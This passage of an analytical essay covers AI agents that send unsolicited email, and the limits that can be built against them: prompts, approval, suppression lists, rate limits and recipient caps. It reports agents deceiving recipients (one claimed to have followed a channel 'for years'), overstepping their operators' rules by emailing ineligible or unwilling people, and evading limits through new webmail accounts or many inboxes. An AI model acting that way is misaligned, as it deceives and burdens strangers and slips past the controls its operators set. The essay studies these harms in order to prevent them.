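An agent should have a reason to write to a particular person that doesn't apply equally well to hundreds of others. It has to have this reason before it chooses the recipient, because a language model can always supply one afterwards. One check is whether the agent would have left the person out without that reason. A question about an odd measurement in an ecologist's paper would pass, because she is one of the few people who can answer it. ColonistOne's question about what to read would be harder to justify, since many ecologists could have answered it.

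This duty needs adjusting for the flat owner, who has no reason to prefer one plumber to another. It is enough that each plumber does this kind of work nearby and invites enquiries about it. The main limit is on how many plumbers he asks.

Honesty requires more of an agent than disclosing that it is an AI. Anthropic's standard rules out misleading implications as well as false statements. A plumber who gets an enquiry will probably assume that the customer is asking two or three other firms. If the customer is asking forty, her chance of getting the job may be nearer one in forty than one in three, and she might not want to spend twenty minutes on a quote. The agent could tell her how many firms it has contacted. It also shouldn't pretend to know the recipient, as an AI Village agent did when it claimed to have followed a gaming channel "for years". Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous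 lui parliez mal* reports that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy bans bots disguised as humans.

Proportion means that each extra message should be worth what it costs everyone, including the person who reads it. Suppose that plumbers' prices for the tap are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and that the flat owner takes the lowest. With n quotes, the expected price is:

100 + 100 / (n + 1)

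The expected price is $125 with three quotes, $110 with nine and about $102 with forty. The nth quote lowers it by 100 / (n × (n + 1)) dollars. If the flat owner counts only the four cents it costs to send an email, he should get 49 quotes. If he also counts a dollar for each plumber's time, he should stop at nine. Going from nine to forty would save him about $7.50 and take $31 worth of the plumbers' time.

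Even nine is probably too many, because preparing a quote usually takes longer than two minutes. The exact number depends on invented prices, but each extra quote generally saves less than the one before and takes a plumber just as long. The same method would justify far more letters for the patient with a rare disease, because the right answer could save her life.

Finally, an agent should stop contacting anyone who asks it to. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department*, a 1970 case on unwanted advertisements, the US Supreme Court wrote that a mailer's right to communicate must stop "at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". The Court was interpreting a law about mail sent to homes, and a professor's work inbox is less private than a home. But the moral reasoning carries over well, and a professor shouldn't have to explain a refusal to an agent any more than a householder has to explain one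 to a mailer. ColonistOne therefore acted badly when it wrote to a professor to object to a complaint, even if it never wrote to that professor again.

The refusal should also bind the principal. Otherwise the flat owner could get round it by starting a second agent or opening another mailbox. One of the iLands emails to Kgomo included the line "no is a complete answer". That is the right principle, though he notes that a recipient could find out whether the sender meant it only by refusing.

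Silence is harder to interpret, because it can mean the recipient is busy, never saw the message or doesn't want to reply. One reminder may be fair if the matter is important to the recipient, such as a security flaw in her website. For most other messages, the agent should take silence as a refusal, as the Princeton-Radboud team did. Otherwise people who never asked for the first message would have to write back to prevent a second.

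## Restraint built into the agent

An agent will stop after contacting three plumbers, or avoid contacting someone again after a refusal, only if somebody has set it up to do so. The company that develops the language model can train it to hold back, and can ban certain uses in its terms. The operator can write limits into the agent's prompt, the instructions it reads before it starts work, or put code between the agent and its mailbox to check each message. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical agent that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan, a mistake that several parties could have prevented. The user in that example would see the charge, but most of the burden of unsolicited email falls on recipients, so the people who could fix a failed safeguard may never notice the failure.

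### Training and usage policies

Restraint trained into a model applies in every product that uses it, including those whose operators never considered the strangers it might contact. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sending an email counts as a side effect, and models should favour approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. The model and its user should also agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may do and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording this scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. It doesn't suggest a field for how many strangers the agent may contact, though an operator could add one.

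The same document forbids models to pursue self-preservation or gather resources as goals of their own, but a model may do both when they serve its instructions. Earning money is part of the job on iLands, so the rule doesn't prohibit an agent there from emailing strangers to pay for its tokens.

Training also works only most of the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent was trained to ask its user before actions such as sending an email. In tests it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes communications. OpenAI considers the lower figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. But an enquiry about a tap is not high-stakes, and at 91% the agent would send about four of forty enquiries without asking. The test also measured only whether the agent asks, and an agent that always asked would still send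 all forty if the flat owner said yes.

Usage policies are contracts between a developer and its customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans generating or distributing spam, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, list spam alongside fraud and impersonation. Neither policy defines spam, and specialists disagree about what the word covers. For example, emailexpert considers AI Village's thank-you notes textbook spam under Spamhaus's test, but arguable under guidance from M3AAWG, an industry group against email abuse whose guidance focuses on bulk mail disguised as personal mail. An operator can't tell from the word alone whether forty tailored enquiries would break either policy.

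The companies have specific rules for a few kinds of recipient, while others, such as plumbers and professors, are covered only by the general ban. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits agents from spamming government services, emergency systems and crisis helplines. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits campaign messages at scale, while Anthropic's policy bans sending automated messages at scale to voters and officials if the messages conceal that an AI produced them.

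Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do, and it may warn, throttle or suspend those who break its rules. It must first learn of the violation, but recipients, if they complain at all, will complain to the sender or their mail provider, and they probably don't know which model wrote the messages. These policies give a developer grounds to act against a customer, usually after the messages have gone out.

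### Written limits and a check before sending

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent will limit its own mass emailing. Voroshilov told an agent to email quarterly updates for an invented Hong Kong asset management firm. The database held 415 records, but only 14 people were eligible, meaning current clients who qualified as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to email anyone ineligible. The emails went only to a log.

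One version of the prompt stated who was eligible, while the other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". With the vague prompt, the agent wrote to ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it emailed 220 people. With the eligibility rules written down, it wrote to ineligible people in four of 15 runs. The paper's abstract gives two, which matches a milder version with three complaints. The agent often argued back, and in one run it told the manager that the size of the database was not the relevant measure. But in all 15 of those runs it made at least one search that ignored a rule, so it had often assembled a list of ineligible people before deciding not to use it.

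A single sentence in the prompt therefore prevented most of the bad runs. The evidence is thin, because Voroshilov worked alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, and nearly all the runs used one DeepSeek model, although two short runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave similar results. The contacts were already in the firm's records, and the limit concerned consent rather than how many people the agent contacted. Nobody seems to have published a test that gives current models an errand like the leaking tap and counts how many strangers they write to, or one that measures how often they decline to email a thousand people.

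Voroshilov also tried a check that compared each recipient with the eligibility rules before each send. In runs with the vague prompt, this check and a log, the agent attempted two to 12 ineligible sends per run, and the software refused them all. But the agent wasted a lot of effort. These runs took 38 to 51 steps, and two of them reached nobody. When the agent also had a clear purpose and a restricted search tool, runs took 19 to 25 steps. Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient by itself. His figures support that for the check, but the written purpose alone failed in four runs.

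Code can reliably enforce rules based on data such as an address, a date or a count, but it can't judge whether a question deserves a professor's time. It also blocks only the route it was written for. Willison first thought that AI Village should have cut off its agents' mail accounts instead of telling them not to send unsolicited email, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. An instruction in the prompt can cover routes that nobody thought to block, but the model may not follow it. Operators who want restraint therefore need both code and instructions, though those who want volume won't write either.

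### Who approves the message

The simplest rule is to forbid all unsolicited contact. Like strict opt-in, this would deprive plumbers of enquiries they want, and the flat owner would have to write to them himself. That makes the rule too strict for a household errand. It is much more reasonable for an agent with a vague goal like AI Village's, because the agent's users may not have wanted it to contact anyone.

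Under a second rule, a human approves each new recipient. In the phishing experiment, checking an email took about a minute, which costs the flat owner 50 cents if his time is worth $30 an hour. Each enquiry then costs him 54 cents instead of four. If plumbers' prices are again spread evenly between $100 and $200, he should stop at 13 quotes instead of 49. Approval restores some of the effort that used to hold senders back, but only if he reads what he approves. If he clicks "yes" after two seconds, he should stop at 41 quotes.

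People do approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company also tested 1,053 paid participants in a coding session where one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the flat owner had to approve a separate message to each of forty plumbers, that would already be forty prompts.

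Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, and testers in a dummy environment had less to lose than people working on their own files. But independent evidence is consistent with Anthropic's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

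A careful reader might approve all forty anyway, because each prompt shows one polite email to one plumber. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action. In Voroshilov's runs, the problem was who received the emails. Every email was well written and accurate, so a compliance officer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

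Approving a whole batch at once lets the user see how many people the agent will contact. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that already ask users to approve a plan instead of every step. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people examine plans more closely. The 39% isn't a rate of caught mistakes, however, because a programmer may reject a plan just because she prefers another design. For outreach, a useful approval prompt would show the full list of recipients, their number, the message text, and perhaps an estimate of the time they will spend on it. Code should then restrict the agent to that exact list and text, because an agent can deviate from what its user approved.

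Apart from fatigue, approval is weak because the person who approves the messages also benefits from them. The flat owner may see the full list and be happy to get forty quotes. His approval protects him from his agent's mistakes, but it protects plumbers only if he cares about their time. AI Village's later rule handles this better because staff, who have nothing to sell, must ask whether a message has substantial value for the recipient.

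The remaining option is to let the agent use its own judgment within a budget, such as five new people per errand. The user spends no time on approvals, and each errand can reach only a set number of plumbers. The budget should count people per errand rather than messages per day, because even ColonistOne's cap of 50 emails a day would have allowed it to write to more than 18,000 strangers in a year. A fixed number will sometimes be wrong. For example, five is too few for a patient with a rare disease.

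| Rule | Cost to the flat owner | Plumbers contacted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsolicited contact | He writes to plumbers himself | None by the agent | Blocks welcome enquiries |
| Approval for each recipient | About a minute each | 13 if he reads, 41 if he only clicks | People stop reading |
| Approval for a batch | A minute or two in total | As many as he accepts | Extra names cost him almost nothing |
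| Agent's judgment within a budget of five | None | Up to five | The number may not suit the errand |

For ordinary errands, the best arrangement is probably a small budget, with batch approval if the agent needs to exceed it. The user then sees few enough prompts that he might read them. An agent whose goal doesn't mention contacting anyone should start with a budget of zero.

Automated review could eventually replace some of these approvals. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check, which blocks risky actions and allows safe ones, would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. In the coding study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Those figures cover only coding, and it is unclear whether the check would stop an agent from sending a fortieth polite enquiry. An email is irreversible and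 leaves the user's own systems, both of which the check screens for in Claude Code, but it also looks harmless.

### Forty plumbers, step by step

An agent still has to decide whom to contact within its budget. It could work through these questions in order, with the leaking tap as an example.

1. **Is contact needed?** A worn washer may be a ten-minute repair that the flat owner can do himself, or the building may have its own plumber. If he has tried the repair and it failed, or doesn't want to try, the answer is yes.

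2. **Can public information answer the question?** Many plumbers publish their area, opening hours and call-out fee. The agent can read forty websites without taking up any plumber's time, and drop those who don't cover the street or don't do small jobs. Plumbers often won't give a price before they see the job, so the agent should ask mainly who can come this week and what a visit costs.

3. **Who is the smallest useful set of people?** With the same spread of prices, a third quote lowers the expected price by $8.33 and a fourth by $5. Three is therefore the right number if each enquiry takes a plumber roughly ten to seventeen minutes, valued at $30 an hour. The agent picks the three who look most suitable.

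4. **Has any of them refused?** The agent checks its record of refusals and looks for a notice on each website, such as "phone enquiries only". It replaces anyone who has refused with the next plumber on its list.

5. **Did the first three settle it?** The agent tells them that it is an AI, that it has asked three firms and when it needs an answer. If one of them offers an acceptable visit, it stops. If all three decline or the deadline passes, it writes to three more.

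6. **When should it stop following up?** It sends no reminders, because a plumber who wants the work will answer. Once the flat owner has chosen, it tells the others who offered a visit, so that they don't keep a slot free.

Suppose each plumber has an even chance of making an acceptable offer. All three then fail to make one only one time in eight, and the average errand reaches about 3.4 plumbers instead of forty. This restraint can slow the errand, because each extra round may take a day. If water is pouring through the ceiling, the agent should contact more plumbers at once and give them an hour to answer.

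The same questions would have stopped some of the recorded cases early. An agent could perform a random act of kindness without emailing Rob Pike. A textbook or library search could often have answered ColonistOne's question about what to read in ecology, so most of those letters would have failed at the second step. However, the procedure depends on honest answers, because code can enforce only the fourth step and the numerical parts of the fifth and sixth.

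### Remembering who refused

A suppression list is the easiest of these safeguards to build. Dutch AI Agency's *Code-as-promise* (2026), written by one of two agents that run an outreach experiment, describes a working example. The agents' sales emails ended with "Reply STOP and we will not email again," but for about two weeks no code enforced this promise. The first STOP arrived on 3 May 2026, and the agents noticed it about 11 hours later.

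Their program now opens the list before every send and compares the new address with each entry, ignoring capitalization. If it finds a match, it logs the attempt and blocks the message. If the list file is missing, it blocks all messages. An agent that loaded the list only once, in the morning, would still write in the afternoon to someone who had refused at noon. If a missing file counted as an empty list, deleting it by accident would let the agent write to everyone who had ever refused. The code and its tests took about half an hour to write. By the agency's account, it had received one refusal so far, so the system has had little real-world testing.

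The program can act only on recorded refusals. "STOP" is easy to detect, but a model has to interpret replies such as "we're fully booked until spring", which is a refusal for now, or "who gave you this address?", which probably means no. A scheduled follow-up may go out before such a reply is interpreted and recorded, so the agent should check both new replies and its list of refusals before sending each message.

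Carrying a refusal over to other channels is harder. The two agents also post on GitHub and on Farcaster, a social network. Their stated rule is that a refusal on any channel should apply to all of them, but their code enforces this only for email, and elsewhere they have to remember it. An email address doesn't show which username or phone number belongs to the same person. Matching by name would block other people who share that name, and searching for all of someone's accounts would mean compiling a profile of a person who has just asked to be left alone.

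When a recipient refuses further contact, an agent can add more than the email address to its do-not-contact list. It usually found the address on a page that also gave a name, a firm and a phone number, so it can add those too and ask its user about doubtful matches later. For a plumber, this would cover most of the ways a customer might reach her. The list should belong to the user, so that the next agent he starts inherits it. It also needs protection. Dutch AI Agency keeps its list in the code repository, where anyone with a copy can read the addresses of people who asked not to be contacted again.

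### What web crawlers did

Programmers faced a similar question in the early 1990s, when crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, began to overload small servers with rapid requests. In 1994 Martijn Koster proposed the robots exclusion standard. A website owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers should avoid in a file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address and which crawlers are supposed to read first. Koster's guidelines for crawler developers also asked them to identify the crawler and its operator, and to space out its requests.

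David Eichmann's *Ethical Web Agents*, from the same year, set out similar duties. People should be able to trace an agent's activity to its operator. The agent should work at a pace that suits the capacity of the server it visits and respect any limits the server's owner sets. An email recipient might ask for similar things, with the recipient's attention in place of the server's capacity.

Nobody enforced the standard, as Koster stated in his proposal. The main search engines followed it for decades anyway. They had good reason to, since websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent and could block a crawler that misbehaved. Even well-meaning operators made exceptions. In 2017 the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, said it had stopped following robots.txt files on US government and military sites because they interfered with its work. Compliance remained voluntary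 when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, formalised the rules in 2022.

TollBit, which sells websites a way to charge AI crawlers, reported that about 13% of requests from AI bots ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, set up new websites that banned all crawlers and then asked the AI search company Perplexity about them. Perplexity still gave detailed answers. Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser, and said that OpenAI's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. TollBit and Cloudflare both have a commercial interest in such findings, and Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's.

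Perplexity also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked a question is different from crawling. Google likewise exempts most of its user-requested fetches from robots.txt. The operator of an outreach agent could similarly argue that the agent is only asking on behalf of a person. But a server does the same work for either kind of request, and a plumber spends the same two minutes on an enquiry whether or not a real customer is behind it.

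Email recipients have less protection than website owners had in 1994, when robots.txt gave owners a way to state which pages crawlers could visit. People have no agreed file for stating who may write to them and about what, although a line on a contact page could partly serve that purpose. Website owners can also block a crawler that ignores their instructions, whereas recipients usually have to read an agent's message to learn that it ignored theirs.

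## Rate limits set by mail providers and agent platforms

A company that carries an agent's mail can hold back a message before the recipient sees it, even if the agent's operator doesn't try to limit what the agent sends. Providers such as Gmail do this to incoming mail, and companies that supply agents with mailboxes do it to outgoing mail. Both often use rate limits, which restrict how much one sender may send in a given time.

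### How a rate limit works

Engineers often use a method called a token bucket. Each sender has an imaginary bucket of tokens, which here are permissions to send and have nothing to do with the tokens that model providers charge for. Each message uses up one token. The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full, and a sender whose bucket is empty has to wait. If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r per hour, the most anyone can send in t hours is:

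B + r × t

Suppose the flat owner's agent has to email forty plumbers, and its bucket holds a maximum of ten tokens, starts full and gains two an hour. It can send ten emails at once. After that it can send one every half hour, so the fortieth plumber hears from it 15 hours later. Over the first 24 hours it could send at most 58 emails. Once it stops, the bucket refills in five hours and then stays at ten, so the agent can't send hundreds of emails at once after a quiet week.

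The capacity limits bursts, and the refill rate limits long-run volume. A plain daily count is simpler but handles bursts badly. Nylas, which supplies mailboxes to agents, allows each free account 20 emails a day and resets the count at midnight UTC. An agent could therefore email twenty plumbers just before midnight and the other twenty just after. Nylas also limits each customer's live applications to five emails a second. It queues short bursts above that rate, usually for a few seconds, and refuses further messages once the queue is full. In a guide for programmers, Nylas recommends adding an hourly cap of 50 emails, because an agent with only a daily limit could use it up within minutes.

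Slow sending mostly protects mail servers and gives the operator time to notice a mistake. Sluice's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation for a tool that checks agents' outgoing mail, warns that an agent stuck in a loop can send thousands of emails in minutes. But if an agent sends an enquiry to forty plumbers, slow sending helps them little, because all forty still get it by the next day. A rate limit would save their time only if the agent's sending allowance refilled so slowly that the agent had to choose which plumbers to ask.

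### Rules for bulk senders

The large mail providers have rules for bulk senders, but these rules don't cap how much anyone may send. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up all the mail from one primary domain, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its mail between subdomains. A single day at that volume makes the domain a bulk sender permanently.

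Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* also gives 5,000 messages as the threshold for the company's consumer email services. Yahoo's *FAQs* say only that a bulk sender sends a "significant volume" and that the company won't specify a threshold, although people sometimes attribute the 5,000 figure to Yahoo too.

All three companies require bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from, using three standards. Under SPF, the domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a signature to each message that shows who signed it and whether it has been changed since. DMARC ties these checks to the sender address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner tell providers how to handle mail that fails. The standards make it harder to forge a sender, but unwanted mail can pass them as easily as any other mail.

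The other requirements come from the same Google page, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*:

| | Gmail | Yahoo | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or more | Below 0.3% | No threshold given |
| Unsubscribing | One click for marketing mail, within 48 hours | One click for marketing mail, within two days | Must be easy to find and use |
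| Possible consequences | Spam folder, rejection, or no help with delivery problems | Spam folder or rejection | Junk folder, then rejection |

A sender's complaint rate is the share of its messages that recipients mark as spam. Yahoo counts only mail that reached the inbox, so a sender can't lower its rate with messages that nobody saw. Google says that rates above 0.1% hurt a bulk sender's delivery. Above 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages, Google also stops helping the sender with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

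One-click unsubscribing relies on a hidden line in the message that lets the mail program show its own unsubscribe button. Google doesn't reject marketing mail without this line, but warns that recipients are more likely to report such mail as spam. The button removes people only from the message's list, so the same sender could still email them from another list.

Google's rules don't apply to mail sent to accounts on Workspace, the version of Gmail for organisations. They therefore don't cover mail to a plumbing firm or university that uses Workspace, although plumbers and professors are among the people agents have most reason to contact.

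### Mailboxes made for agents

Companies that supply mailboxes to agents cap how much each customer may send, at least on free plans. ColonistOne sent 2,150 emails in 95 days. The table shows how many emails or new recipients four suppliers' free plans would have allowed in that time.

| Supplier | Limit on the free plan | Most it allows in 95 days |
|---|---|---|
| AgentMail | 100 emails a day | 9,500 emails |
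| Nylas | 20 emails a day from each of three mailboxes | 5,700 emails |
| Mails.ai | 25 new people a day for a new customer | 2,375 people |
| InboxAPI | Five outside recipients at a time, replaceable after five days without contact | About 95 people |

AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?*, Nylas, Mails.ai's *Send limits, and the error codes behind them* and InboxAPI each give sending limits. ColonistOne could have sent all its letters under any of the first three if it had spread them evenly. Only InboxAPI's limit would have forced it to be selective, though an agent looking for a plumber could still do so by contacting five recipients at a time.

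A limit on new recipients curbs unsolicited outreach better than a limit on messages. Mails.ai exempts any address the customer has written to before from its limit on new recipients, so an agent can carry on a long conversation without using up its allowance. But the exemption also covers unwanted follow-ups, such as the ten that the *Wired* writer got from one agent. Mails.ai also raises the allowance automatically as a customer's account ages.

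Paying customers face much weaker limits. AgentMail's Startup plan allows 15,000 emails a day. Nylas sets no daily cap on paid plans. Its Pro plan includes 50,000 emails a month, and each additional thousand costs 80 cents or less, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

AgentMail has a stricter rule for agents that open their own mailboxes. Such an agent can send only ten emails a day, and it can write only to the person it named at signup until that person verifies or claims the account. This is a sensible default because at least one person knows that the agent can send mail before it writes to strangers.

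Suppliers also look at how the mail is received. Nylas measures complaints and hard bounces, which are permanent delivery failures, such as mail to an address that doesn't exist. It recommends keeping complaints under 0.1% and hard bounces under 2%, and may pause a domain that stays well above those rates. Nylas' earlier *Agent Account usage limits* allowed free accounts 200 emails a day. Under those limits, Nylas reviewed an account at 5% bounces or 0.1% complaints, and paused it at 10% bounces or 0.5% complaints.

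Nylas now measures whole domains instead of single accounts, so an operator can't escape a bad record by opening another mailbox on the same domain. But pausing a domain also stops the well-behaved agents on it.

Bounce limits work well against agents that invent addresses. Of the roughly 300 emails that AI Village's agents tried to send to charities and journalists, only a few dozen reached anybody, so a 10% bounce limit would have stopped them early. It wouldn't have stopped the thank-you note to Rob Pike, because his address was correct.

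### Why a tailored letter gets through

Mail providers also judge senders by their reputation, a record of earlier mail from the same source and how people reacted to it. Yahoo considers the domain, the server's IP address and the links in the message, among other things. It warns that a sudden jump in volume can make a sender look hacked.

Reputation gives established companies a selfish reason to restrain their agents. *Your Agent's Outbox Is Your Next Deliverability Incident*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, explains that all the mail a company sends from the same domain shares one reputation. If a sales agent annoys enough people, customers' password resets may also end up in spam folders. The post recommends suspending an agent once its complaint rate reaches about 0.05%, well before Gmail would react.

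A sender with a disposable domain has much less to lose. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe Have an Abuse Problem* describes a new service that lets an agent register a domain, pay for it and set up a website with little human help. The agent can also set up SPF and DKIM, so its mail passes these checks on the first day. MailChannels sells protection against email abuse and admits that it isn't neutral, but a new domain does have no past abuse for providers to judge it by. They can only treat every new domain with suspicion, which also affects honest newcomers.

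An agent that sends 23 tailored letters a day gives these systems few signals to detect. It stays far below 5,000 messages, and its volume never jumps. One complaint would push the day's complaint rate above 4%, but a percentage of 23 messages means very little. Nylas, for example, doesn't measure domains that send very little mail. The letters also share too little text for a filter to recognise them as one campaign, and polite ones probably draw few complaints.

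Criminals used this gap before AI agents did. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026), a history of who controls software that acts for its users, describes how the best-resourced abusers moved from bulk spam to targeted fraud as filters improved. Detecting targeted messages takes different methods and more computing power than detecting bulk spam. An honest agent that writes individual letters benefits from the same weakness, even though it isn't trying to evade detection.

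The providers ask for more than they enforce. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* advises senders to make sure recipients have explicitly opted in, particularly if they have never received mail from that sender. Almost no first email to a stranger meets that standard, and Gmail couldn't enforce it without blocking most enquiries from new customers.

### Nine hundred letters to one person

Even a strict cap on each sender can leave one recipient with more mail than they can read. Suppose a platform has 90,000 agents, roughly as many as iLands had in October 2026, and each may send one message a day. If 1% of them write to the same person on the same day, that person gets 900 messages, which would take 30 hours to read at two minutes each.

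The 1% is hypothetical and much higher than anything on record. Even by the higher count, in Mint, Jeff Sebo received only about seven emails a day from iLands agents. That many tailored emails is already a nuisance, but it is less than a hundredth of the number in the example.

Agents are also likely to choose the same people, because many run on similar models and search the same public pages. For example, both agents that wrote to Jay had found the same comment he had written. The one that offered research introduced itself as an iLands agent, in a message he quotes on the DB Pro website.

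Lowering the sender cap further would be a clumsy solution. To reduce the 900 messages to ten, the platform would have to limit each agent to one message every 90 days, which would leave the flat owner with a leaking tap for months.

Senders can also get around a cap by using more accounts. AgentMail recommends sending ten emails each from 100 inboxes instead of 1,000 from one, partly to avoid mail providers' limits on single addresses. emailexpert reports that M3AAWG, the industry group against email abuse, considers it deceptive to use several accounts to bypass limits. AgentMail's customers still have an overall daily limit, but no such limit applies across accounts at different suppliers. MailChannels gives the example of an abuser who runs fifty accounts, each at 90% of its limit, and so sends 45 times as much as one account is allowed to.

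### Limits on what one person receives

A recipient cap avoids this problem by assigning a token bucket to each recipient. Suppose a professor's bucket holds five tokens and gains two a day, and every letter from any agent on the platform uses one. The platform's agents can then send her at most 19 letters in a week, no matter how many agents there are.

By default, Sluice limits a customer's agents to ten emails a day to any one address. That limit would be too high to help Sebo, who received about seven a day on average, and it applies only to one organisation's agents. Nylas lets its customers limit how many messages an agent's mailbox receives each day, a protection that a professor might also want.

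Recipients should be able to choose their own limits. A plumber with no work next week may want every enquiry she can get, while a fully booked one may want none. Once a plumber reaches her limit, the platform can immediately tell a flat owner's agent, which can then ask a less busy plumber. This saves the first plumber time and helps spread the work.

A recipient cap alone could be unfair to people who ask later in the day. In the earlier example of a town with 40 plumbers, suppose 40 households need a plumber each day. If each plumber accepts ten enquiries a day, there are 400 places, or ten for each household. But if agents for ten households write to all 40 plumbers at dawn, they take every place, and the other 30 households can't reach anyone. Limiting each errand to ten plumbers would prevent this, so the two kinds of cap work best together.

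A rival could also fill a plumber's allowance with fake enquiries every morning. To make that harder, the platform could limit each principal to one place in the plumber's allowance, however many agents that principal runs. The platform would then have to know which agents belong to whom.

Platforms can also remove duplicate approaches, as iLands said it was considering after the complaints. If five agents want to sell Jay a report on his competitors, the platform could let one write and hold back the rest for a month. Each agent writes its own letter, so the platform would have to compare what the agents are asking for rather than their wording. It would probably need a language model to read every letter, which is a real intrusion on the senders.

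This works better for sales pitches than for customers' enquiries. Forty people with leaking taps may send a plumber nearly identical questions, but they aren't duplicates, because each person has a separate job to offer. The platform could still save her some work by reusing her answers. If she tells one agent that she is booked until spring, the others don't need to ask.

### A shared register of refusals

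An agent's own suppression list covers only people who have refused that agent or its principal. With a shared register, a recipient could refuse once, and every participating platform would check the register before sending, much as telemarketers check the National Do-Not-Call Registry. The register would need a few categories of message, since many plumbers would refuse sales pitches but accept inquiries from customers.

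Someone would have to keep a register of refusals. A platform could easily do this for its own agents, but recipients would have to refuse again on every other platform. A public body could cover every platform and would have no outreach to sell, though it would probably take years to set up. Mail providers are in the best position to enforce refusals because they handle all of a person's incoming mail, wherever it was written. But they would first have to recognise which messages came from agents, and senders have good reasons to hide that.

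A list of people who want to be left alone is also a list of working addresses, which spammers would like to have. The register could store a code computed from each address instead of the address itself. A platform would compute the code for an address it already had and look for a match. This gives some protection if the list leaks, but a thief could still test millions of likely addresses against the stolen codes. While the codes remained secret, limiting how many addresses each platform may check per day would slow this kind of guessing.

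Capping the messages a recipient gets across several platforms raises a different privacy problem, because whoever keeps the shared count could learn who writes to whom. A patient whose agent contacts forty clinics wouldn't want a central database to record that. The operator could avoid most of this problem by storing only the number of messages each recipient had received and deleting it every day. Gamba and colleagues note that the GDPR already restricts how services share and keep data about senders' reputations, so a European register would probably have to store about that little anyway.

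The register should also confirm each refusal by sending one message to the address concerned. Otherwise a competitor could enter a plumber's address and cut her off from customers without her knowledge.

None of this binds a sender who moves to a platform that doesn't take part. A platform that respects refusals will lose some customers, particularly the heaviest senders, to one that doesn't. An operator can also run his own mail server, as the agent that wrote to Schneier claimed to do. MailChannels supports a proposed standard called AAuth, which would let domain sellers, hosts and mail companies see that the same agent is acting for the same person. These companies could then withdraw the agent's access everywhere. Mail providers could encourage platforms to take part by treating mail from non-participants more strictly, but much of the burden would fall on small senders.

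### The cost to small senders

Gamba and colleagues describe an earlier case in email, where volunteers in the 1990s began to publish shared blocklists of network addresses that sent spam. Any mail server operator could use the lists, the criteria were fairly transparent, and a blocked sender could dispute the decision in public. The system had serious faults. Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, which cut off entire regions or providers along with the spammers.

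From the mid-2000s, spammers used networks of hijacked computers, and large mail providers responded with filters trained on data from many customers. Only those providers had enough data to build the best filters, and they didn't tell senders why a message had failed. M3AAWG became the main forum for coordination, but it restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings. Ordinary users got much cleaner inboxes, but small and independent senders faced obstacles that they often couldn't see or challenge.

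Gamba and colleagues argue that filtering improved at the same time as public challenge was lost, but they leave open whether one required the other. Volunteers may never have been able to keep up with industrial spam, but that doesn't explain why the large providers shouldn't tell blocked senders the reason and let them appeal.

New limits on agents could repeat this history. If providers respond to agents by distrusting every unfamiliar domain, a freelancer with a new website may never reach her first client, while a company with an old domain and a marketing department is barely affected. Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all its requirements. Read literally, this excludes a student who writes to three professors from her own domain. Yahoo lets new senders ask for a review, though it doesn't promise that their mail will reach the inbox.

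Providers have a reason to keep some limits secret, because a spammer who knows that a provider pauses accounts at a 0.5% complaint rate can aim for 0.4%. Nylas no longer publishes the levels at which it pauses sending. A cap on how many messages a recipient accepts from agents can be public, because a sender who knows that a professor accepts two letters a day can't use that knowledge to send her a third. The cap also doesn't depend on the sender's history, so a student's agent has the same chance of getting one of the two places as a large company's.

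## Making the sender pay for attention

A volume cap stops the flat owner's agent after a fixed number of emails, even if the next one would have been worth sending. A charge leaves that choice to the sender but makes every extra message cost more. If t is the charge, the sender's rule becomes:

p × v > c + t

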